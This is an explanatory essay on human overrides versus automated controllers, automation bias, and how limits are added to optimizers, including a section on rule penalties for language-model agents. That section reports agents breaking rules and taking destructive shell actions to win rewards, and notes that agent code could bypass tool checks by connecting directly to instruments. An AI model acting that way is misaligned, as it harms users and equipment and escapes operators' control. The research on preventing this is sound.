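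*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store from car registrations, weather and sales histories, and recommended removing weak sellers. The merchants who chose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months and more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the merchants in most stores and the software in a randomly chosen minority. The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

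For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The software has no sales history for a new part, but merchants can ask the suppliers, who already sell the part to car dealers for warranty repairs and know how often it fails. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from interviews and the experiment did not test it. The evidence for the gain on new products is stronger than the evidence for the overall loss, because the gain was significant at the 1% level in every robustness check, while the loss often reached only the 10% level.

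The overall result was negative because new products are rare. In a later experiment at a spare parts chain, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele counted 521 growing products out of 17,476, or about 3% (web appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025).

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, the online fashion retailer that employs three of the four authors. An algorithm sets each product's discount in each country, and category managers can override it with a deeper one. The first experiment covered 32,000 products and blocked only those overrides that a company formula predicted would do badly. Blocking them raised profit, but this is little evidence about overrides in general, because the researchers had picked the unpromising ones. The second covered 650,000 products and blocked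 every override in the test group. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly, although overrides that the formula rated highly did raise profit.

Zalando's managers followed fashion closely and could spot a trend before it reached the sales data. But because each was responsible for many products in many markets, they set the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm adjusted discounts to local demand. In that respect the algorithm was more sensitive to context than the managers, which is the reverse of Norbert's contrast.

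A stake in the outcome can also distort decisions. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that managers' overrides improved the model's forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when the managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

People are most clearly useful against gross errors. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe a textbook that automatic pricing listed at $23 million and another program that priced thousands of products at a penny, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. No one was checking the textbook's price, though anyone who knows what a textbook is for would have seen at once that it was wrong.

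### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation itself partly determines whether anyone is watching and would know what to do. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can leave its hardest parts to people who are no longer prepared for them. Strauch, who had retired from the National Transportation Safety Board, compared her argument with later accidents in a 2017 tribute also called "Ironies of Automation".

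Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, plus the new task of watching the machine. Operators who no longer control the process by hand lose the skill, so that "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one". They also lose their sense of what state the plant is in, and need time to rebuild it before they can make sensible decisions. Watching the displays does not prevent this, because nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails.

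She saw a deeper problem with checking the machine's decisions. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the person supervising it has no good way to tell which decisions to reject. The operator also usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Strauch describes a cruise ship accident that follows this argument closely. The captain and staff captain engaged an automatic navigation system and set it for the wrong sea state. The ship began to wander. When alarms showed that the steering had reached its turn limit, they raised the limit, which silenced the alarms and allowed larger swings. About 17 minutes after engaging the system, they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. He saw the ship turning harder and harder and, not knowing about the settings,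 switched off the automation and steered by hand, as operators learn to do. His corrections made the swings larger. The ship heeled 24°, and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge had written that an operator who takes over "may set the process into oscillation".

In three landing accidents over thirty years, the pilots left control of the airspeed to the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, and did not notice in time that it was no longer holding the speed they had chosen.

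| Accident | Chosen speed (knots) | Actual speed (knots) | What the autothrottle had done | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 | 155 | about 185 | Malfunctioned | 0 |
| Amsterdam, 2009 | 144 | 107 | Malfunctioned | 9 |
| San Francisco, 2013 | 132 | about 112 | Switched to a mode that did not control speed | 3 |

All of these pilots depended on the airspeed for their own lives, yet they did not keep watching it. In San Francisco, the pilots, their instructors and the airline's managers did not know that the autothrottle could stop controlling speed in that way, because Boeing had not told its customers.

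Accident reports alone cannot show that automation made flying worse, because they leave out the flights on which it prevented a crash. Strauch notes that the United States had two or three major airline accidents a year when Bainbridge wrote, and far fewer by 2017. He credits better equipment, procedures and training, among other things. Bainbridge's ironies can be real even if automation saves lives overall. Strauch also cites some experimental support for Bainbridge, a study by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller.

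Her main remedy was for operators to practice controlling the process by hand from time to time, or to train in a simulator if that was impossible. The airline in the San Francisco accident instead required as much automatic flight as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Bainbridge pointed out that simulators are limited, because nobody can program a fault that nobody has thought of.

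Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend the argument from automation to training, procedures and design. They define an irony as a solution that makes its problem bigger. They argue that engineers have long treated the variability of human behaviour as a fault to be removed, even though systems work only because people vary what they do to cover whatever the designers failed to imagine. In one of their examples, a hospital had new patient monitors for heart surgery, and before every operation technicians had to plug in the cables, label each channel, zero the sensors and call up a particular window so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff came to call this the "normal" screen, though the monitors showed it only after someone had set it up.

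They argue persuasively that such repairs are common and that nobody counts them, because investigators study failures more than successes. But they don't estimate how often human variability rescues a system and how often it causes the trouble. The cruise ship's second mate was also adapting. Kesavan and Kushwaha could measure the cost of variability because they could compare people's decisions with the software's, and on most car parts the variability lost money.

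### Trusting the machine too much

The operators Bainbridge describes cannot check the machine well, but other operators fail to check it even when they could. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, sometimes even against contradictory evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish two forms in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows an incorrect instruction from the automation.

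Many drivers have stopped paying attention while using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. In 2016, weeks before Autopilot's first fatal crash in the United States, Tesla's then president wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while dealing with emails and calls. The driver who died had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add alerts and controls, and by the following April the regulators were investigating whether the recall was adequate.

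Errors of commission can happen even when people have plenty of time to think. The UK Post Office prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches after a faulty accounting system showed money missing. Managers accepted that hundreds of postmasters had started stealing, despite substantial evidence that the software was wrong. They had context that a machine with a narrow objective lacks, but they still trusted the software's figures.

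Telling operators to be more sceptical does not solve this. Kahn and colleagues also examine the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system, where a bias against the automation caused the harm.

### Waymo's injury record

People and software now do roughly the same driving on the same streets. Waymo compared its cars' record over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with that of human drivers. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

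| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and that anyone can check. The human rate needs more adjustment. It comes from police records, which Waymo weighted toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo then raised the rate based on an estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

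An independent study supports the direction and roughly the size of the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reports that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, while other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. People therefore probably caused many of the rear-end crashes that remain in Waymo's table.

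The human benchmark averages all drivers, including those who are drunk, drowsy or reading a message. An alert driver would do better, but nobody is alert on every mile, and the average is the right comparison for deciding who should drive most of them. The benchmark is less informative about unusual events. It excludes freeways, and the closed-lane incidents of 2026 would not have counted anyway, because nobody was hurt. Injury crashes per mile is itself a proxy objective, and it omits the ambulance that had to wait and the road crew that jumped aside. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would not have driven on after the Cruise collision. That conclusion concerns one unusual event, and it is consistent with a large advantage for software across millions of ordinary miles.

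### How rare, and how costly

These results fit together if people do better on unfamiliar decisions and worse on familiar ones. Suppose a share q of decisions is unfamiliar, a person's override gains an amount g on each of those, and it loses an amount l on each familiar one. Letting people override everything pays only if

q × g > (1 − q) × l

At the spare parts chain, q is 3%, the share of products that are growing, so overriding is worthwhile only if g is more than 32 times l. No single car part is likely to be worth that much. In a chemical plant, the unfamiliar case may be an explosion and g could be thousands of times l, so a habit of overriding that wastes money in a shop could be worthwhile there. By the same inequality, human overrides are harder to justify if they can also cause disasters on ordinary days, as the second mate's did.

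Much of the loss disappears if people decide only the unfamiliar cases. Zalando's formula separates promising overrides from unpromising ones, and a retailer can sort products by age. Sorting is harder in a control room because a controller with a narrow objective cannot flag unfamiliar cases. A person has to notice them, and people do this poorly after watching a quiet display for hours.

Time to think helps only if the person also has information that the machine lacks. The car-parts merchants had both, since they could ring a supplier. The Post Office's managers had years but relied on the software's own figures. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, operators in Edmonton, hundreds of miles away, had more than 17 hours to think. They decided that the alarms came from a gap in the flow, which happens when a pipeline runs over hills, and twice restarted the pumps to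 close it, forcing more oil out through the break. Their explanation fitted everything on their screens, and they believed it until someone at the site told them about the oil.

Human operators therefore do better than narrow controllers at rare, new and many-sided decisions, when they have time, practice and a source of information outside the control loop. Controllers do as well or better where decisions come fast, repeat often and depend on statistics, as with braking distances and stock levels. Even under fairly good conditions, operators can miss consequences. The Iberian grid operators calmed the oscillations but used up their voltage margin.

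Designers can sometimes give operators the time they need. Bainbridge suggested that a process should shut itself down when it detects a failure, as long as stopping does no damage. A chiller, for example, can stop for an hour while someone walks down to listen to it. Operators of aircraft and power grids have to be ready before anything goes wrong, because those systems cannot stop while someone investigates.

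## Side constraints: how limits are added to an objective

An operator may know that rooms get damp when the chilled water is too warm, but cannot watch its temperature all day. An engineer can write that concern into the controller as a side constraint, a limit the controller must keep even when breaking it would improve the objective. The engineer has to choose a measurable quantity to represent the concern, a limit on that quantity, and a response for when the controller cannot stay within the limit. To prevent dampness, for example, the engineer might limit the water temperature to at most 8 °C. This fixed limit does not fit all conditions, since 10 °C may be fine on a dry winter day and 8 °C may be too warm on a very humid one.

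### A cap on the water temperature

Suppose a controller can set the water temperature x anywhere from 5 to 12 °C, the plant draws 200 − 10x kilowatts, and the rooms become uncomfortable when the water is warmer than 8 °C. An optimizer that minimizes only power sets x to 12 °C, and the plant draws 80 kW. With the limit x ≤ 8, it sets x to 8 °C, and the plant draws 120 kW, so keeping the rooms comfortable takes 40 kW more.

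The engineer could instead add a penalty of w kilowatts for each degree above 8, so that the controller minimizes

200 − 10x + w × max(0, x − 8)

Above 8 °C, each further degree saves 10 kW and adds w to the penalty. If w is 9, the controller picks 12 °C, as it would with no penalty. If w is 11, it picks 8 °C. At exactly 10, every setpoint from 8 to 12 °C scores the same. An engineer who slowly raises the weight from zero therefore sees no change until the setpoint jumps from 12 °C to 8 °C, and no weight makes 9 °C the single best setpoint.

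The number 10 is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best achievable objective would improve if the limit were relaxed by one unit. Moving the limit from 8 to 9 °C would save 10 kW. According to the theory of exact penalties, a penalty proportional to the violation gives the same answer as the limit itself once its weight exceeds the multiplier, provided that some setting satisfies the limit. But *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018) points out that the multiplier is unlikely to be known beforehand. Solving the problem with the limit in place would reveal it, but would also make the penalty unnecessary.

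The multiplier also changes with conditions. If each degree saves 15 kW on a hot afternoon, a weight of 12 that held the water at 8 °C all spring will let it rise to 12 °C. A very large weight avoids this, but *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) notes that beyond some weight the computer can no longer detect changes in the rest of the objective.

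Squaring the penalty removes the jump. The controller then minimizes 200 − 10x + w(x − 8)², and the best setpoint is 8 + 5/w, or 12 °C if that is lower. A weight of 5 gives 9 °C and a weight of 50 gives 8.1 °C, but no finite weight gives exactly 8. The best setpoint still depends on the load. If each degree saves 20 kW instead of 10, a weight of 5 gives 10 °C.

In machine learning, trying out a weight can mean a full training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable weight took seven runs, while a method that uses the limit directly can do it in one. They criticize a slightly different penalty, which applies to the quantity itself and not just to the excess over the limit. In the cooling plant, this penalty would be w × x, and a weight just above 10 would lower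 the water to 5 °C, where the plant draws 150 kW. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in some problems no weight on such a penalty gives the same answer as the limit.

Ramirez and his colleagues also object that penalties make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Raising the cooling plant's limit from 8 to 9 °C is a visible change that someone can question, whereas lowering a weight from 11 to 9 looks like routine tuning, even though it warms the water by four degrees. They accept penalties for preferences that people are willing to trade, but not for requirements that are not negotiable.

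### Limits on a total

A controller that makes many decisions in sequence often needs a limit on a total, such as the hours of discomfort in a season. The constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c at each step to the states, actions and rewards of the ordinary kind. The task is to find the policy that maximizes

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value, meaning the average over everything that might happen, and d is the budget. The usual method combines the two lines into one expression, the Lagrangian:

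L(π, λ) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ × (E[Σ γᵗcₜ] − d)

Here π is the policy and λ, which cannot be negative, is the multiplier. For any fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary problem with the reward r − λc, which standard learning programs can handle. The software then adjusts the multiplier by a rule such as

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

where η is a small step size. Spending over the budget raises λ, and spending under it lowers λ. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) recommends changing λ much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can adapt to each value. The rule is a form of integral action, with the overspending as the error. It can find the right price without anyone knowing it in advance, but it can also oscillate, as integral loops do.

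Because the constraint applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still have a very bad day. Suppose the cost is the number of degree-hours above 8 °C, and the budget is 1 per day with no discounting. A policy that holds 8 °C for 95 days and then runs at 12 °C for all of day 96 meets the budget exactly. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a broader version, which Kadota and colleagues introduced in 2006, that limits functions of the total cost. This version could limit the chance of a very bad day.

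A limit on an average can also allow large swings. If the cost is x − 8, so that cold hours offset warm ones, the cooling plant's multiplier λ never settles. While λ is below 10, the controller runs at 12 °C and λ rises. Once λ passes 10, the controller jumps to 5 °C and λ falls. The water spends about three sevenths of the time at 12 °C and the rest at 5 °C. Its temperature averages 8 °C, as the limit requires, and the plant averages 120 kW, but the rooms are clammy for about ten hours a day. An engineer can prevent this by counting only the degrees above 8 and setting the budget to zero.

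*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that a similar problem can arise even when the cost is sensible. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two options by coin toss at each step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

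No fixed weights on the two regions can ensure that an agent learns this. If one region has the higher weight, the agent has no reason to visit the other. If the weights are equal and low, the agent returns to the base after every visit, so the regions together get only half of its time when the task requires two thirds. If the weights are equal and high, the agent stays in one region forever. At the one value between low and high, every policy scores the same, including the bad ones.

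Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the multipliers keep changing while the agent works. When the agent neglects a region, that region's multiplier rises until the agent goes there. They prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, the agent then meets every long-run requirement and comes close to the best possible score. In their example, the best Lagrangian value equals the best constrained value, yet adjusting multipliers never settles on the right policy. This contradicts *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), which claims that this equality guarantees reaching the optimal policy.

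A more practical drawback is that a learned multiplier that starts at zero rises only after the agent has gone over budget, so the agent breaks the limit while it learns, as *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) notes. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but in an occupied building people would have to endure them.

### What each method guarantees and needs

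| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a fixed weight | Compliance only if the weight exceeds the multiplier | A good guess at the multiplier |
| Penalty with an adjusting multiplier | Average cost close to the budget in the long run | Tolerance for violations during learning |
| Hard limit in predictive control | Every predicted value stays within the limit | An accurate model, and a plan that complies |
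| Soft limit in predictive control | The controller always has an answer | A weight for violations |
| Ranked limits | A lower limit never displaces a higher one | An agreed order |
| Safety filter | The system stays in a safe set | A model, current readings and a fallback action |
| Independent interlock | The equipment stops at a threshold, whatever the software commands | Its own sensor, and a safe way to stop |

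Predictive controllers can include limits directly in their search for the best plan. Qin and Badgwell surveyed the commercial products in 2003 and counted more than 4,600 applications. Most of the applications that vendors had classified were in oil refining. All the products set hard limits on inputs such as valve positions, which is easy because a controller can always choose a position within the valve's range. Most products set soft limits on outputs, since a large disturbance can push a temperature past its limit whatever the valves do.

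If the chillers cannot cool water below 9 °C one afternoon, a hard maximum of 8 °C leaves the controller with no solution. It then has no input to send, and an auxiliary controller has to take over, as *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains. A soft limit lets the controller choose 9 °C, with a penalty for exceeding the limit.

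Some of the products let engineers rank their limits. When the controller cannot satisfy all of them, it drops the lowest-ranked one. Another product optimizes its most important variable first, then holds that result fixed while it optimizes the next. With a ranking, engineers don't have to set numerical trade-offs between limits, but the smallest gain on a higher limit outweighs any loss on a lower one. A wrong order can also be dangerous, as it was when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses.

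A safety filter leaves the objective alone and checks each action just before the equipment carries it out. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that is known to be safe, and a rule for intervening. The filter has to exclude some states that are still within the limit. One of the paper's test cases is a small simulated car on a track, which can reach 1.5 metres per second and brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. Stopping from full speed takes more than a metre, so a car heading straight for a wall one metre away at that speed cannot brake in time, although it is still on the track. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which some sequence of actions can keep the car on the track indefinitely.

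If the model is right and the filter replaces every action that fails the check, a system that starts in this set stays in it. The simplest filters switch to the fallback at the edge of the set. They interfere as little as possible, but the controls can switch rapidly back and forth if the main controller keeps pushing the system towards the edge.

A control barrier function makes the correction gradual. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For water that must stay at or below 8 °C, h can be 8 minus the temperature, if the plant can change the temperature quickly enough. The filter then requires that

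h(next step) ≥ (1 − s) × h(now)

so that each step uses up at most a share s of the remaining margin. Suppose the water is at 7 °C, s is 0.5 and the optimizer asks for 8 °C. The filter allows 7.5 °C, then 7.75, then 7.875. If s is 1, it allows 8 °C at once. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses s in this way to set how early the filter intervenes. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the optimizer's request, a rule that *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) writes as a least-squares problem. It changes nothing if the request already complies.

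Finding h is the hard part. One classical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes the largest possible safe set on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the simulated car's five variables produce 10 billion points, and a chiller plant with 50 readings would have far too many points to compute. Engineers instead use simpler functions or train neural networks to approximate h, which can weaken the guarantee.

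Reinforcement learning researchers often use the word "shield" for a filter that works out which of an agent's actions are safe in each state and blocks the rest. A shield can protect the plant from the first day of training, when a learned multiplier would still be too low. But according to *Physical AI* (2026), a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that are physically possible, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. Because a filter can override the controller, a false reading can make the filter dangerous, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

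An independent interlock is a separate sensor and switch that stops the equipment when a reading passes a threshold. A chiller typically has one that shuts off the compressor before the evaporator freezes. Interlocks need no model of the plant, and if they are properly separate, errors in the main software cannot disable them. But an interlock is also a controller with a very narrow objective, like the overvoltage relays in the Iberian blackout.

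### Rules for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents face the same choice between limits and penalties. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) study agents that make phone calls and handle support requests for people. Li works at Pine AI, which builds such agents. An agent might settle a billing dispute by calling outside business hours or repeatedly calling someone who does not answer. Training that rewards only the settlement cannot teach the agent to avoid such calls, and may even encourage them, since breaking rules can make success look more likely.

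A common training method has the model try the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing, even if some attempts broke rules that others followed. Li and Shi added a program that checks each action against a written list of rules and subtracts a penalty as soon as the model breaks one.

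In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents had to follow rules such as not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the penalties, violations fell to near zero and success stayed high. The tests also included a benchmark in which the agent types real shell commands and a program checks for destructive ones.

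| Measure, per episode | Outcome reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions | about 4 | about 13 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The difference in success is within the variation between training runs. But the model was small and rarely solved these tasks, so the result shows little about how much success a more capable agent would lose by following the rules.

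These penalties had fixed weights, which Ramirez and colleagues advise against. They may have worked because following the rules barely affected success. If obeying a rule doesn't reduce success, its multiplier is zero, and in principle any positive weight is enough. The penalties worked only alongside a reward for success. With the penalty alone, the success rate fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Li and Shi also found that training was more reliable when they gave credit for following a rule and included a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour.

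Fixed weights do worse when the limits conflict with the task. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for better system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each conversation. Their agents handled customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The search limited how often the agent asked for a human colleague, how many more tool calls it made than a reference solution, and how long the prompt was. CAPO gives each limit its own multiplier, which rises when the best prompts break that limit and falls when they stay below it.

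CAPO met every limit in all six settings, which paired three businesses with two models. Two methods that scored prompts with fixed, equal weights each did so in one setting, and a third, which ranked prompts without weights, never did. CAPO's task success was higher than the starting prompt's in four settings, the same in one and lower in one, where it fell from 55% to 45%, but the starting prompt had broken two limits there. The tests were small, with airline scores moving in steps of five points, which suggests about 20 tasks.

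The same researchers also trained agents directly under fixed penalties, and the results resemble the jump in the cooling plant. On the shop tasks, an agent built on a smaller model and trained under light penalties solved 25% of its tasks but made 109% more tool calls than the reference solution, when the limit was 60% more. Heavier penalties, including a doubled weight on tool calls, cut the excess to 2%, but the agent solved only 2.5% of its tasks.

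A better prompt does not make a limit enforceable. Dong and colleagues warn that prompt optimization does not replace hard safeguards where actions are irreversible or the stakes are high. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, language-model agents operate scientific instruments. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) advise treating such an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". A prompt can tell the agent not to move a motor past a certain point, but the model may misinterpret or misapply the instruction, and the prompt cannot physically stop the motor.

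Du and colleagues recommend setting limits on travel, speed and exposure in the instrument's firmware or control system, which should refuse any request outside them. A gateway between the agent's computer and the instruments can make every channel read-only except the few that a task requires. This restriction holds whatever code the agent writes, whereas a script can bypass a check inside one of the agent's tools by opening its own connection to the instrument. A lock keeps two programs from operating the same instrument at once, and a human operator can override the agent immediately. Du and colleagues base this advice on their experience of running such agents and do not measure how often agents ignore limits in their prompts. The argument does not depend on that rate, because even one mistake can damage an instrument.

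### Where limits fail

The best setting often lies exactly on a limit. In the cooling plant, the optimizer chooses the 8 °C limit and never 7.9 °C. When the objective and all the limits are linear, a best plan always lies at a corner where limits meet. Qin and Badgwell note that noise can shift these corners and make the controller's target jump around. In one of the airline tests, CAPO's prompt led to 104.9% excess tool calls against a limit of 105%, and it was 4,980 characters long against a limit of 5,000. New tasks could easily have put the tool calls over the limit.

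A plant that runs at its limit has no margin for sensor error, so engineers set the limit tighter than necessary. At 10 kW per degree, the plant uses 5 kW more with a limit of 7.5 °C than with a limit of 8 °C.

The optimizer also uses up slack that may have been protecting something else. Suppose the cooling water in a building has always run at 7 °C out of habit, and a laboratory with an undersized cooling coil has come to depend on it. Nobody wrote a limit for the laboratory because it never had a problem. An optimizer with an upper limit of 8 °C raises the temperature to 8 °C, and the laboratory overheats even though the controller has stayed within every limit.

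Limits can also conflict. If the electricity company caps the plant at 110 kW, the water must be at least 9 °C, and no setpoint satisfies both this cap and the comfort limit. A controller with hard limits then has no solution, while one with ranked limits gives up comfort or breaks the electricity cap, depending on the order. A person might ring the electricity company or move people out of the dampest rooms. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that AI systems should also have options beyond the usual ones, such as asking for clarification, handing the decision to a person, or doing nothing. They also argue that a system must first work out which requirements apply in a situation and which of them may not be traded away. Their paper proposes a framework but does not show that a system can do this reliably.

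None of these methods protects a concern that nobody thought of. With the water capped at 8 °C, an optimizer that also controls the fresh-air dampers can still save electricity on a hot day by letting in less outdoor air, which makes the rooms stuffy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument still applies to every attribute that has neither a limit nor a place in the objective, so a new limit can shift the damage to one of those attributes. Li and Shi wrote their penalties by hand from the rules of each domain, and they describe finding such rules automatically as an open problem. In most plants, the limits come from the people who run the equipment and from engineers who study how it could fail.

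## Writing down operators' unwritten rules

The people who run a cooling plant rarely have to state its limits in full, because the controller does much the same thing every day and they can step in when it does something odd. An optimizer that considers thousands of combinations of settings needs those limits in advance, in a form that software can check. DeepMind, Google and Trane, which makes cooling equipment and building controls, found it hard to specify these limits when they let a learning program run two real chiller plants. One trial ran from July to November 2021, and Luo and colleagues published the results in 2022. Learning methods have advanced since then, but much of the difficulty was in getting people to state their rules, which a better algorithm alone would not have solved.

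### Two plants on alternate days

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus. The other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Trane's existing controller, which followed fixed rules, was the benchmark at both sites. The learning agent's objective was to minimize the plant's energy use, and every five minutes it could change 12 settings. At one of the sites they were:

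| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature at each of three chillers (3 settings) | 40–52 °F |
| Number of chillers running | 0–3 |
| Number of cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling tower water temperature | 40–100 °F |
| Flow of water to the towers | 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
| Number of pumps on the tower loop | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled water loop | 12.5–20 psi |
| Number of pumps on the chilled water loop | 1–3 |
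| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0–3 |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42–52 °F |

In free cooling, cold weather chills the water and the compressors stay off.

Engineers and facility managers wrote 59 limits on these settings and 24 on the readings that result from them, such as the water temperature in the common pipe. The agent could always obey the limits on settings, but to obey the limits on readings it had to predict them. At each step the agent generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the 59 limits. For each combination it predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading would reach in the next 15 minutes.

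Ten neural networks made every prediction, and the amount by which they disagreed served as a safety margin. For a reading that had to stay at or below u, a combination passed only if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. With a limit of 45 °F, a prediction of 44.6 °F passes if σ is 0.3 and fails if σ is 0.5. The agent usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use from those that passed, with a penalty for disagreement here too. About 5% of the time it tried a promising combination that the networks disagreed about, in order to learn from the result.

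The agent and Trane's controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers dropped the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the trials, so the savings over a typical plant might be larger. But the agent saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the machines were near capacity and it had fewer options. The trials ran mainly as the weather cooled after summer, so savings might be smaller over a full year in a hot climate.

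Luo and colleagues report that the occupants were as comfortable as before, but nobody surveyed them. The evidence is that the agent kept to the managers' limits about as often as the old controller did. A concern missing from the 83 limits would have come to light only if somebody complained or a manager noticed it. Alternating the controllers from day to day also hides slow effects, because both used the same chillers. If one controller wore out a bearing faster, the other would have run with the worn bearing the next day.

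### What the managers could not list

The managers could say whether a particular situation broke a rule, but they could not list all the rules beforehand. They had never had to think about the plant that way. The old controller followed a fixed set of rules that kept many settings the same throughout the historical record, so the managers had not needed to set limits on them.

Some of the rules were also hard to write as mathematics. One limit on a temperature t had the form

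t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o − l₂))))

The limit moves between two values as another reading, o, changes, with three degrees added for tolerance and an overall ceiling. Suppose o is the outdoor temperature. A manager might say "we can run it warmer when it's mild", meaning that 50 °F water is fine when it is 60 °F outside but the water should be 42 °F when it is 80 °F outside. With a ceiling of 52 °F, the limit is 52 °F on a 60 °F day, 49 °F on a 70 °F day and 45 °F on an 80 °F day.

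Once the agent was running, some of the written limits turned out to be wrong. On some steps, they ruled out every possible action. Limits that looked sensible alone could conflict. For example, one rule might require a pump for every running chiller, another might allow only two pumps at night, and a third might require three chillers when the load is high. On a hot night, no action satisfies all three. When the agent had no permitted action, the old controller took over the plant while the researchers worked out with Trane which limits conflicted and which ones the plant needed.

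Other limits were too tight. The researchers regularly compared the agent's decisions with the old controller's, and several times they found that the old controller had done something the agent would also have done if its limits had allowed it. They relaxed those limits with Trane's help. Past practice is a useful but inconclusive check on a stated rule. If the old controller broke a limit, the limit may be too strict, or the plant may have been running badly for years without anyone minding.

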